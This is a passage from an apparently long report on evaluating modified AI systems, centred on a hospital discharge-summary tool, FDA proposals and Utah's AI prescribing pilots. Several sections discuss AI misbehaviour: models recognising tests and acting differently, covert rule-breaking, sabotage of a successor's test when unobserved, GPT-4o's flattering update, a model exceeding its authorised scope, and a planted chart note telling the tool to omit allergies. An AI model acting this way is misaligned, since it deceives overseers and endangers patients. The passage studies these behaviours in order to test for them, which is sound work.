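All of this requires the assessor to put a number on their confidence in the improvement, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had done so. For a bug fix, they suggest 50 percent as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. Even that figure is harder to justify when the vendor fine-tunes the summary tool for house style, because the change isn't meant to reduce omitted allergies. The results of the vendor's earlier updates would be better evidence than its intentions.

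The reason for expecting an improvement matters, as well as the degree of confidence in it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, distinguish a replacement built from scratch by better methods from an old system with an added safety check. In the first case, the assessor knows only that systems built the new way are usually better than those built the old way. In the second, the assessor has a reason to expect this particular system to be at least as safe as its predecessor, however safe the predecessor was.

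With only the first kind of claim, an excellent old record can eventually count against the new system. The longer the old system runs without failure, the more likely it is that it was an unusually good product of its method, and the harder it is for an ordinary product of the better method to match it. This can also happen when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Salako and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car tested in one city and then deployed in another. As the record from the old city grew, the number of clean miles required in the new city fell at first, then rose without limit.

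A successor model trained from scratch resembles the replacement built by better methods. A vendor's claim that its new models are generally better than its old ones doesn't show that the old model's record on allergies applies to the successor. If the vendor instead keeps the same model and adds a filter that holds back drafts that omit an allergy, the old record supports the new version much more directly.

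For that stronger kind of claim, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, derive a formula that matches the two-possibility model. When the old record is extremely long, the formula gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. With the hospital's invented figures, 60 clean tasks would let the reviewers be at least 92 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.5 percent, and 600 would let them be at least 99 percent confident. A record of only 3,000 old tasks would support somewhat less confidence.

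The paper acknowledges that, under its formula, a new version would need no testing if a regulator required only 90 percent confidence and the assessor already had 90 percent confidence in the improvement. Anyone who wants to skip testing therefore has a reason to overstate that confidence, so the hospital should not accept the vendor's figure.

### "Proven in use"

Safety standards have mostly avoided these calculations by setting strict conditions on old evidence. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako and colleagues. They consider this too harsh, arguing that small changes can destroy a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record becomes less relevant but still matters.

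*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the case for strictness. Even if a self-driving car has proved safer than human drivers over years of use, a software update could introduce a major safety problem that the old data would not predict. This argument is stronger for AI models than for conventional software, because harmless-looking training weakened safeguards in many of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier.

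Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to count old evidence in part, rather than keeping or discarding all of it. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated safely through the winter and now faces easier summer conditions. Under their assumptions, which include 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones.

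That works out to a discount of about 0.12, but a hospital shouldn't use that number. The researchers chose the inputs for illustration, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. The car's software also stayed the same throughout, and the researchers left software updates to future work. Still, the example suggests that a reasoned allowance for old evidence can be much smaller than one half, even when the system hasn't changed.

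### Testing for a loss of quality

Serious failures are too rare for a hospital to measure small changes in their rate, but it can measure ordinary quality. Suppose physicians judge 90 percent of the old version's drafts good enough to sign with only minor edits. In a non-inferiority test, the hospital sets a margin in advance, here five percentage points, and the new version passes if the data rule out a larger drop at the chosen confidence level.

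The number of drafts needed from each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2q(1 − q) / δ²,

where q is the success rate of 0.9 and δ is the margin of 0.05. The value of z₁ limits the chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. For a 5 percent chance, it is 1.645. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, which is the chance of passing a version that is really as good as the old one. For 80 percent power, it is 0.84. The result is about 445 drafts per version.

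A two-point margin would require about 2,780 drafts per version. The hospital can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same charts, because the test then depends only on the charts where one version succeeds and the other doesn't. If that happens on 6 percent of charts, about 150 charts are enough for the five-point margin. But the method is little help with serious failures. To rule out an increase in their rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the hospital would need more than 12,000 drafts from each version if it gave the two versions different charts.

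The choice of margin is a clinical judgment. A five-point margin would let the share of unsatisfactory drafts rise from 10 to 15 percent, a 50 percent increase. Regulators don't supply a standard figure. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the question of how much change is acceptable among the gaps in current knowledge.

### How small losses add up

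A single permitted loss may be tolerable, but a tool that changes every few months can get slightly worse each time. In the invented example, a version one point worse than its predecessor has about a 60 percent chance of passing the test with 445 drafts per version. If ten such versions pass in turn, the success rate falls from 90 to 80 percent, and physicians receive twice as many unsatisfactory drafts. The tenth version would almost certainly have failed if the hospital had compared it with the baseline version instead of the ninth.

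Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that occurs when a new drug slightly worse than the standard treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and so on. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical AI. They simulated one policy that compares each modification with the version in use and one that compares it with the version first approved. Neither policy guarantees a limit on errors, and quality regularly declined under such simple policies.

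Comparing each new version with the original prevents the margins from adding up, but an improved tool can still lose its improvement. If one version reaches 96 percent, the next can fall to 86 percent and still be within five points of the original 90. The hospital should therefore compare each new version with the one in use as well as with the baseline. The baseline also changes whenever the hospital fully vets a later version, so the hospital should set a fixed minimum to prevent a series of full reviews from lowering the standard step by step.

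The other problem is repeated testing. If a vendor submits 20 versions that are each the full five points worse than the original, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Feng and colleagues designed policies that limit errors across the whole series of tests, not just in each one. In their simulations, these policies controlled the decline without blocking many real improvements. A hospital could do something simpler by limiting how many versions a vendor may submit each year and making the test stricter with each further attempt.

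### Related tasks, changing patients and hidden misconduct

The rule of three assumes independent tasks, but summaries from one ward involve similar patients, templates and record-keeping habits. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation within it. If the 3,000 old summaries came from 30 wards, with 100 from each, a correlation of only 0.05 would make them equivalent to about 500 independent ones and raise the upper bound from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

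*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even a slight correlation between tests can produce dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when the earlier evidence is weak, more clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence, because a very long clean run may mean that the tests are repeating one another rather than that the system is reliable. A hospital gains more by spreading its test charts across wards, diseases and record formats than by adding charts of the same kind.

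A failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the tool fails on 0.05 percent of ordinary patients and 1 percent of transplant patients, whose drug lists are long. If transplant patients make up 5 percent of discharges, the overall rate is about 0.1 percent. If the hospital opens a transplant unit and their share rises to 30 percent, the overall rate more than triples to 0.34 percent, although the tool hasn't changed. Even the better approval policies have this weakness, because the methods that prevent bio-creep control errors only if the data keep the same pattern throughout, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). The hospital can reduce the problem by keeping separate counts for its main types of patient and reweighting them when the mix changes.

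Some engineers doubt that reviewers should rely much on calculations like these. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from the way software was developed, because the standard's writers had no confidence in the available methods. The objection applies most directly to a vendor's claim that a better development process makes its new version safer, and less to counts of completed tasks, provided reviewers take the assumptions behind those counts seriously.

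Deliberate misconduct is a harder problem, and it matters most for models trusted with safety research. Suppose a model would sabotage a test of its successor only when it could do so unnoticed, and that such an opportunity arises once in 10,000 tasks. The model has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 tasks without getting one. Its clean record then puts an upper bound on how often it sabotages ordinary work, but doesn't show what it would do when an opportunity came.

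More ordinary tasks may not help. If a dishonest version behaves just like an honest one whenever reviewers are watching, both are equally likely to complete each task without failing. The second fraction in the two-possibility model is then 1, so a 10 percent suspicion stays at 10 percent after 600 tasks or 600,000. To change it, the reviewers need tests on which the two versions would behave differently.

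## Testing the modified system

A hospital needs tests that a worse version of the system would probably fail. To find them, it has to choose the tasks, decide who should run them, and allow for ways the results could be misleading. Some physicians and regulators have looked to medical licensing for a method.

### Licensing an AI system like a doctor

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues (2025) asked whether to license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Patel and Blumenthal (2026), in JAMA Health Forum, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in JAMA, have proposed similar approaches. Patel works at Google, which builds models that such a system would cover. According to an FDA summary quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), two recent proposals, presumably the two from 2026, call for training, licensing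 examinations, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

The argument for copying medicine is that doctors and generative systems (those that produce text, images or other content) both face more situations than a test can cover. The maker of software that marks suspicious spots on a scan can test it on a large sample of scans, but a system that accepts any question in any wording has too many possible inputs for that. No examination can cover every patient either, so examiners sample a doctor's knowledge and reasoning, and then someone watches the doctor work.

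Testing doctors on a sample of questions works partly because their abilities tend to be correlated. A doctor who correctly answers the sampled questions about kidney disease can probably answer the others. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier give less reason to expect this of a model, so a pass is weaker evidence about anything the examination didn't cover.

The analogy is weakest for renewal. In proposals of this kind, renewal mostly comes every year or two, which suits a doctor whose skills change slowly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and, by its own count, made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. A two-year license granted at launch would still have been valid after all five. If a vendor releases a new version every three months, seven versions will enter service between one two-year renewal and the next.

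A license for software therefore needs to require both a short test at each change and a full review on a set date, as the hospital's decision procedure already does.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA says on its page about the paper that it proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for evidence. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

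Lawyers and other specialists disagree about that power. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* concludes that the approach would almost certainly need new legislation. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks most of the testing before sale would fit existing processes and only the controls after sale might need new authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance came only years later. A hospital can use the methods now, but a vendor that follows them can't claim to have met an FDA standard.

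There is also little experience with generative AI devices. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts one, a tool from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It describes the tool as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the spokesperson and Innolitics may define generative AI devices differently. The discharge-summary tool might not count as a device, and the paper doesn't settle which functions do.

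Under the approach the FDA describes, testing before sale has two parts, benchmarking and clinical confirmation. Both apply to the finished product. A high score for the underlying model isn't enough, because the instructions, the safeguards and the screen a physician reads also affect what happens to patients.

Benchmarking means running standard, reusable tests without patients. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells engineering and regulatory services to device makers, lists ten elements from the paper. A maker would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The examples below are for the discharge-summary tool.

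| Element | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | The chart contains a potassium result that someone must act on before the patient goes home |
| Staying within scope | A pasted note in the chart tells the tool to recommend a new drug |
| Admitting uncertainty | The chart names a drug but gives no dose |
| Clinical knowledge | Two drugs on the discharge list interact |
| Gathering information | An allergy appears only in an old clinic letter |
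| Numbers and measurements | A recorded dose is ten times the usual one |
| Communication | A patient who reads poorly has to follow the instructions |
| Robustness | The same notes arrive in a different order, several times |
| Subgroups | Errors are counted separately by age, language and other characteristics |
| Acting with tools | An order fails to go through, and the tool has to notice |

The last element applies only to systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. A system can fail some of the others by being too cautious or not cautious enough. A tool fails the scope test if it refuses reasonable requests or accepts improper ones, and sending every patient to the emergency department counts as a harm.

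A vendor updating the model's house style would naturally test communication and little else. The hospital has more reason to test whether the model still leaves a gap when a dose is missing, since the fine-tuning may have weakened that tendency.

### Five ways to confirm a result in the clinic

A system can do well on benchmarks and still fail on a ward. The FDA lists five ways to check for this, ordered by increasing rigor and patient exposure to the system. It wouldn't require the most demanding one for every device.

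In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the system on real past cases. For the summary tool, these would be old charts whose outcomes the hospital knows. Past charts can't show how a physician will respond to a draft.

In shadow deployment, the system writes drafts for current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see its output. The hospital can compare these drafts with the versions physicians signed. This catches problems that old charts may not contain, such as a new laboratory format, but it doesn't show how physicians would use the drafts.

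Assessors examine returning physicians using standardized patients, who are trained actors. Testers can use the same method on a modified AI system, though it is better suited to a system that talks to patients than to one that reads charts.

In clinician adjudication, qualified clinicians judge the system's work on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. When no single answer is correct, as with a summary, the FDA suggests comparing the output with a panel's consensus or with a typical clinician's work. The choice affects which systems pass, because a panel's consensus is usually better than a typical clinician's work. A system could fall short of the panel and still improve on ordinary care.

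The most demanding option is a prospective study, in which clinicians use the system in patient care and researchers track the results, sometimes after randomly assigning patients or wards. Such a study can measure how the physician and the tool perform together, which the law firm WSGR notes is what the FDA considers appropriate to measure for some uses. Discharge summaries are a good example because a physician has to sign each one. Even if the modified tool makes fewer errors, more of them may reach patients if its drafts become more fluent and physicians read them less carefully.

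### Testing again after a change

The FDA's ideas about monitoring are the most relevant to modified systems. A maker would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain events, including a change to the underlying model, and compare the results with limits set in advance. A license with only a renewal date would not require retesting after such a change. The tests done before sale would become the baseline. Independent clinicians would review samples of real work, and software would watch for gradual decline.

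The FDA has not settled how much it would need to approve. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the maker's own quality records to authorization before release, with predetermined change control plans as one route in between.

The FDA also asks how makers should detect changes that another company makes to the model behind their product, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics had already suggested rerunning a performance test every night. This would catch changes sooner than the weekly test charts described earlier, though using the same charts every night has its own problems.

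The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model developer could describe the model's training data, its known failures in health care, and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. A device maker could cite the file in its application but would still have to prove that its own product was safe. The agency recognizes that developers have little incentive to disclose so much. The incentive is weakest for developers with the most embarrassing information.

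The FDA's most contested question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker promises more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics is strongly in favor. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It also acknowledges that the change would save its customers money before they have any revenue. Lenz observes that the FDA has allowed a similar trade in principle before but been reluctant to make it in practice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the attention to monitoring in an interview with MedTech Dive, but said that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

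Innolitics is right that a test before sale is soon out of date when versions change. But monitoring finds a fault only after the system has made errors, and only if someone is looking for them. Relying on monitoring instead is reasonable for faults that a physician will notice and correct before they reach the patient. It is much less reasonable for an omitted allergy, which leaves no trace in the draft and which the hospital might discover when a patient is injured.

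### What the comments add

The comment period closed on October 19. It drew more than 500 comments with a wide variety of advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and medical technology firms.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for "competency". The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, wants makers to show that a device performs particular tasks under the conditions of its intended use. It argues that a general finding of competence would imply human-like abilities the system may not have. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment provides enough evidence.

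Hospitals require evidence for each task before granting privileges, which supports the Chamber's position. But tests limited to the intended task would have missed much of the damage in the fine-tuning experiments. The reviewer needs detailed tests of the permitted work and a broader set for behavior the work depends on, such as not inventing facts. Passing the broader set shouldn't expand what the system is permitted to do.

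### Test sets that wear out

A test set loses value each time a vendor learns something from it. Suppose a vendor has 20 variants of the summary tool, each of which produces a satisfactory draft 90 percent of the time. It tries them all on the same 500 charts and submits the one with the best score. Chance typically moves a score by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, so if the variants err on different charts, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 2.5 points too high. The vendor would report 92.5 percent in good faith, but the chosen variant would score about 90 percent on 500 new charts.

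Engineers call this overfitting to the test set. It gets worse if the vendor also sees which charts the tool got wrong and adjusts the next version to handle them. The score then rises because the tool has improved on those charts, and the hospital can't tell how much of the improvement extends to other patients' charts.

A team largely from the FDA studied the problem for AI devices that keep changing. In *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms*, Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues (2021) adapted a method that limits how much each test reveals. The developer works with an open set of cases, and someone else holds a hidden set. If a version scores about the same on both, the developer learns only its score on the open set. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the hidden score with random noise added. In simulations,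 this reduced overfitting compared with simply reusing the hidden cases. The protection is limited because each disclosure uses some of it up.

A busy hospital has an easier solution, since it discharges 50 patients a day and can collect new charts faster than it can use them. Most of the work is for clinicians, who have to establish what a good summary of each chart would contain. At ten minutes a chart, 150 new charts would take them 25 hours.

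A related fault is contamination, which occurs when the model's training data already included the test material. The model may then repeat an answer from that data instead of working one out. Innolitics reports that the FDA lists contamination among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. The list also includes a poor match with real patients and saturation, which occurs when nearly every system scores too high to tell apart.

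The test in the running hospital example could easily be contaminated. The vendor fine-tuned the tool on 5,000 of the hospital's old summaries. If the reviewers test it on charts from the same period, the training data will include some of those patients' summaries, and the tool will look better than it is. The reviewers should use only charts created after the vendor collected its data.

Keeping a test secret is harder when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because every test chart passes through them. Another organization can hide the correct answers from the vendor, but not the questions. The contract should bar the vendor from storing test charts or training on them, and the hospital should retire any set of charts it has used for an important decision.

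### Models that recognize a test

Even a fresh, secret test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline reached 0.92. The models are old, and later ones may well do better.

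A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

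A hospital should make its tests resemble the work. A tidy chart for a patient called John Doe, with one obvious trap and an instruction to answer in a fixed format, looks like a test. The hospital should send test cases through its normal record system, with the usual clutter and abbreviations. It can also give the tool the same case in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the tool makes up a missing dose more often in the second form, its results on obvious tests are too favorable.

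This comparison can show that recognition matters, but finding no difference is less informative because the model may have recognized both forms or neither. Shadow deployment on current patients avoids much of this difficulty because the cases are real.

### Who runs the tests and who grades them

The company that made the update usually knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to want it released. Under the FDA's paper, the device maker would still be responsible for evaluating its product, but the agency asks whether independent organizations could hold hidden test data, run parts of the assessment or judge the answers. When the FDA discussed generative AI earlier, AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued that outside laboratories could duplicate the agency's work and might not understand a product well enough to evaluate it, according to RAPS.

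The second concern is fair. An outside tester who doesn't know that a hospital records allergies in two places won't think to test for a conflict between them. That is a reason to have the vendor and the hospital's clinicians advise the tester, which they can do without choosing the final cases or deciding whether the system passes.

A formally independent tester can still depend on the developer for the exact version that customers will receive, enough time to examine it, and the right to publish a bad result. A developer that controls all of these can influence the findings without changing any scores. Hospitals that share a product have more leverage, because they can refuse to install a version until their tester has finished examining it.

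FDA slides on evaluation methods list clinical relevance and the ability to handle new tasks as strengths of expert graders, and cost and disagreement among the experts as weaknesses. A second AI model can grade far more drafts than experts can. The FDA would expect any grader, including an AI model, to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. That would rule out the common shortcut of having a developer's model grade its own output.

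Innolitics suggests that clinicians grade 1,000 reports and that a model, once checked against those grades, grade the other 9,000. It also proposes that experts audit the model's grading, with a target acceptance rate above 95 percent. This approach is good enough for ordinary quality but not for rare failures. Across 10,000 drafts, a grader with a 5 percent error rate makes 500 mistakes, while a tool that omits an allergy once in 1,000 drafts produces only ten omissions. For serious errors, the hospital should have a person check every draft the grader flags and a sample of those it passes. It should also keep the grader's version fixed, because otherwise a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the modified tool.

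### The GPT-4o update that passed

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a modification can get through a developer's checks when it shouldn't. The new version flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

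Before release, OpenAI had run its usual automated evaluations and safety tests, and the results looked good. It had also given the new version to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of people using the old one, and users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy, so it had only these impressions to weigh against the favorable results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

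One of the changes added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users often reward agreement, so training on their ratings can teach a model to agree with them. A trial that measures whether users like the result has the same bias as the training, so a more flattering model may well do better on it.

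The hospital could make the same mistake. If the vendor trains the tool on drafts that physicians signed without changes, and then judges the new version by how often physicians sign its drafts unchanged, both the training and the test reward summaries that look right at a glance, even if they omit an allergy. At least one important test has to measure something that the training didn't reward.

The expert testers' unease was the only sign that something was wrong. It was vague, though, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would rarely release anything. A sensible rule is to delay the release long enough to turn such a worry into a test. OpenAI's testers could have written 50 conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, then counted how often each version agreed. The company later said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even on the basis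 of testers' impressions.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra release that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI acted on a clearer warning. It shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reuters (2026) reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

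A system's scope is what the people in charge have allowed it to do. A system that can use tools might exceed its scope by opening files it wasn't given or contacting a computer outside the task. Tests of knowledge are little help in predicting this, since a more capable model may be better at getting around obstacles, including those put there on purpose. The same concern would apply to the summary tool if it gained the ability to place orders.

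Judging by its version number, the new model looks like a modest step from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release on September 3. If OpenAI had carried over the earlier model's approval because the name had changed so little, this fault could have reached the public. The case also shows why it helps to agree in advance to take a test seriously, since a bad result on scope is easier to act on than a feeling that something is wrong.

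In both cases the developer ran the tests and made the decision. It chose badly in one and more cautiously in the other, and no outsider had the power to change either outcome. Two releases from one company can't show how often developers overlook such warnings, and cases where a developer quietly fixed the problem seldom become public.

### A test plan for the discharge-summary tool

The hospital can now put together a review of the version fine-tuned for house style. It should write down the limits for each part of the review before seeing any results, and keep the baseline version running in the meantime.

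The hospital keeps a list of every serious error that any version has made, with the chart that caused it. It tests the new version on these charts. It also uses rewritten charts that have the same trap but a different patient and drug, because the vendor may have fixed only the original cases. The hospital runs each chart repeatedly, because a fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 90 percent chance of being missed in a single run, 35 percent in ten runs and 4 percent in 30. If a fault that the hospital thought was gone comes back, the hospital stops the review until the vendor explains it.

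**Fresh hidden tasks.** Clinicians select 150 recent charts that the vendor has never had, about the number that the earlier calculation required for a paired comparison with a five-point margin. They include more transplant patients and other difficult cases than an average week would bring, and report the results for those cases separately. Both versions of the system summarize every chart. The clinicians who grade the summaries aren't told which version wrote which, although the new house style may reveal it. An editor can reduce this risk by putting both summaries into the same plain format.

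**Behavior under pressure.** The next tests use people and documents that push the tool toward a mistake. In one case, a physician writes that the pharmacy is closing and asks the tool to fill in the missing dose. When it declines, she insists twice more and says that the last version always did it. In another, a message pasted into the chart tells the tool to leave out the allergy section. Some cases should include a legitimate request that sounds suspicious, so that a tool that refuses everything doesn't pass. If the tool refuses in the first exchange but complies in the fifth, the hospital should record the fifth response as the result.

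**Observed work.** The new version then runs in the background on current patients, and staff compare its drafts with the summaries that physicians sign. They should read the disagreements in full, because a score doesn't show whether the tool or the physician misread a note. In a separate exercise, the hospital plants omissions in drafts about made-up patients, gives physicians a realistic amount of time to review them, and counts how many omissions they catch. If physicians catch fewer in the new style than in the old one, the change in style has made the tool less safe, even if its drafts contain no more errors than before.

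A laboratory can use the same four parts for a model that does safety research, with planted flaws in place of difficult charts. It might ask the model to review a test of its successor that contains a known error, and see whether it reports the error when staying silent would benefit the successor. Some of these tasks should appear unchecked, though people read everything the model does. The laboratory also has a problem that the hospital doesn't, because a research model may be able to search the laboratory's files and may have helped write earlier tests. The examiners should write the hidden tasks without the model's help and store them where neither the model nor its copies can read them.

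## Restoring permissions in stages, with a worked example

A modified system that passes its tests has done well on the cases its testers chose. It will face other cases in real use, so it makes sense to restore its permissions gradually, much as Maine's medical board moves a returning physician from direct to general supervision before issuing a full license.

The hospital could first let the new version of its discharge-summary tool draft for two wards, with a pharmacist checking every drug list before the physician signs. If the drafts are accurate enough, the tool moves to more wards and the pharmacist checks one list in five, chosen at random. Transplant patients are added later, based on separate evidence, because their drug lists are long. Before the trial begins, the hospital writes down which results would justify each step and which would require a return to the baseline version.

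Staff see fewer errors as they check fewer drafts. If they check one draft in five, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 drafts will turn up in their sample about once for every 5,000 drafts written. At 50 discharges a day, 5,000 drafts take 100 days.

The hospital can return to the baseline version quickly only if it has kept that version installed and working with the current record system. Switching back prevents new errors but doesn't correct summaries that patients have already taken home, so the hospital also needs a log of which version wrote each one. If the baseline version has the fault that the update was meant to repair, physicians would have to write the summaries themselves until a sound version is ready.

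### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged review on real patients. Since about the start of 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, which can be extended once by up to 12 more.

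The software may renew about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It must pass difficult cases to a physician.

In October 2026 Utah also let Nolla Health prescribe eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the pilot's stages.

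| When a physician reviews the software's decision | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives it | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, in every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Afterwards, in a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's first stage is short for such a long list of drugs. The signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total for about 190 drugs. Physicians would see an average of 1.3 patients per drug, and some drugs could reach the second stage without any physician having checked a renewal. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a much stronger test than the agreement requires, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. With at least nine classes on the list, that would mean at least 2,250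 prescriptions.

The agreement also sets no passing scores. For example, Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the software, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum rate. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials promised that the software would have to show "consistent safety" before the second stage began. Without a passing score, they have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

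TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software proposed a renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9 percent. Those 9 percent amount to about 65 of every 1,000 requests. From the second stage on, the pharmacy would receive these renewals before a physician saw them.

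Many of the 65 disagreements may be harmless. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disagreements reported so far as minor to moderate at most. But the 91 percent figure may overstate the software's performance, because physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about a new kidney problem, the physician might not have known to object.

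Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot. The state refused because physicians were still checking every renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed different limits for different drugs. It would remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinner apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding and recent or planned procedures, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days.

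This is a good example of granting permission task by task. The first list was also too generous, since it was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state later dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay.

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies set their own benchmarks and deploy first while promising to study performance later. Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was its own study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of cases. Renewing a long-term prescription is a different task that depends more on a record of past illnesses and test results.

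Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarizes a commentary by the Stanford researcher Michelle Mello. It notes that there was no plan for independent evaluation and that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability. The state's policy office agreed with the point about liability and proposed that Doctronic delete its claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

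### What Utah's agreement leaves out

Utah's agreement barely covers changes to the model. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, includes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols", so the company evidently expects to retrain the model. But no clause requires it to announce a new version, repeat the first stage or keep the old version available. If Doctronic retrained the model after the first 1,250 patients, the new version could go straight to monthly sampling, which would be full carry-over.

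The state can add safeguards, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But ending the agreement stops the service for every patient, and the state would first need to know that the model had changed. According to TechTarget, Mello argued in her commentary that once a buyer has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first faced. A clause sending each retrained version back to the first stage would largely solve this problem, and the state could shorten that stage for small changes.

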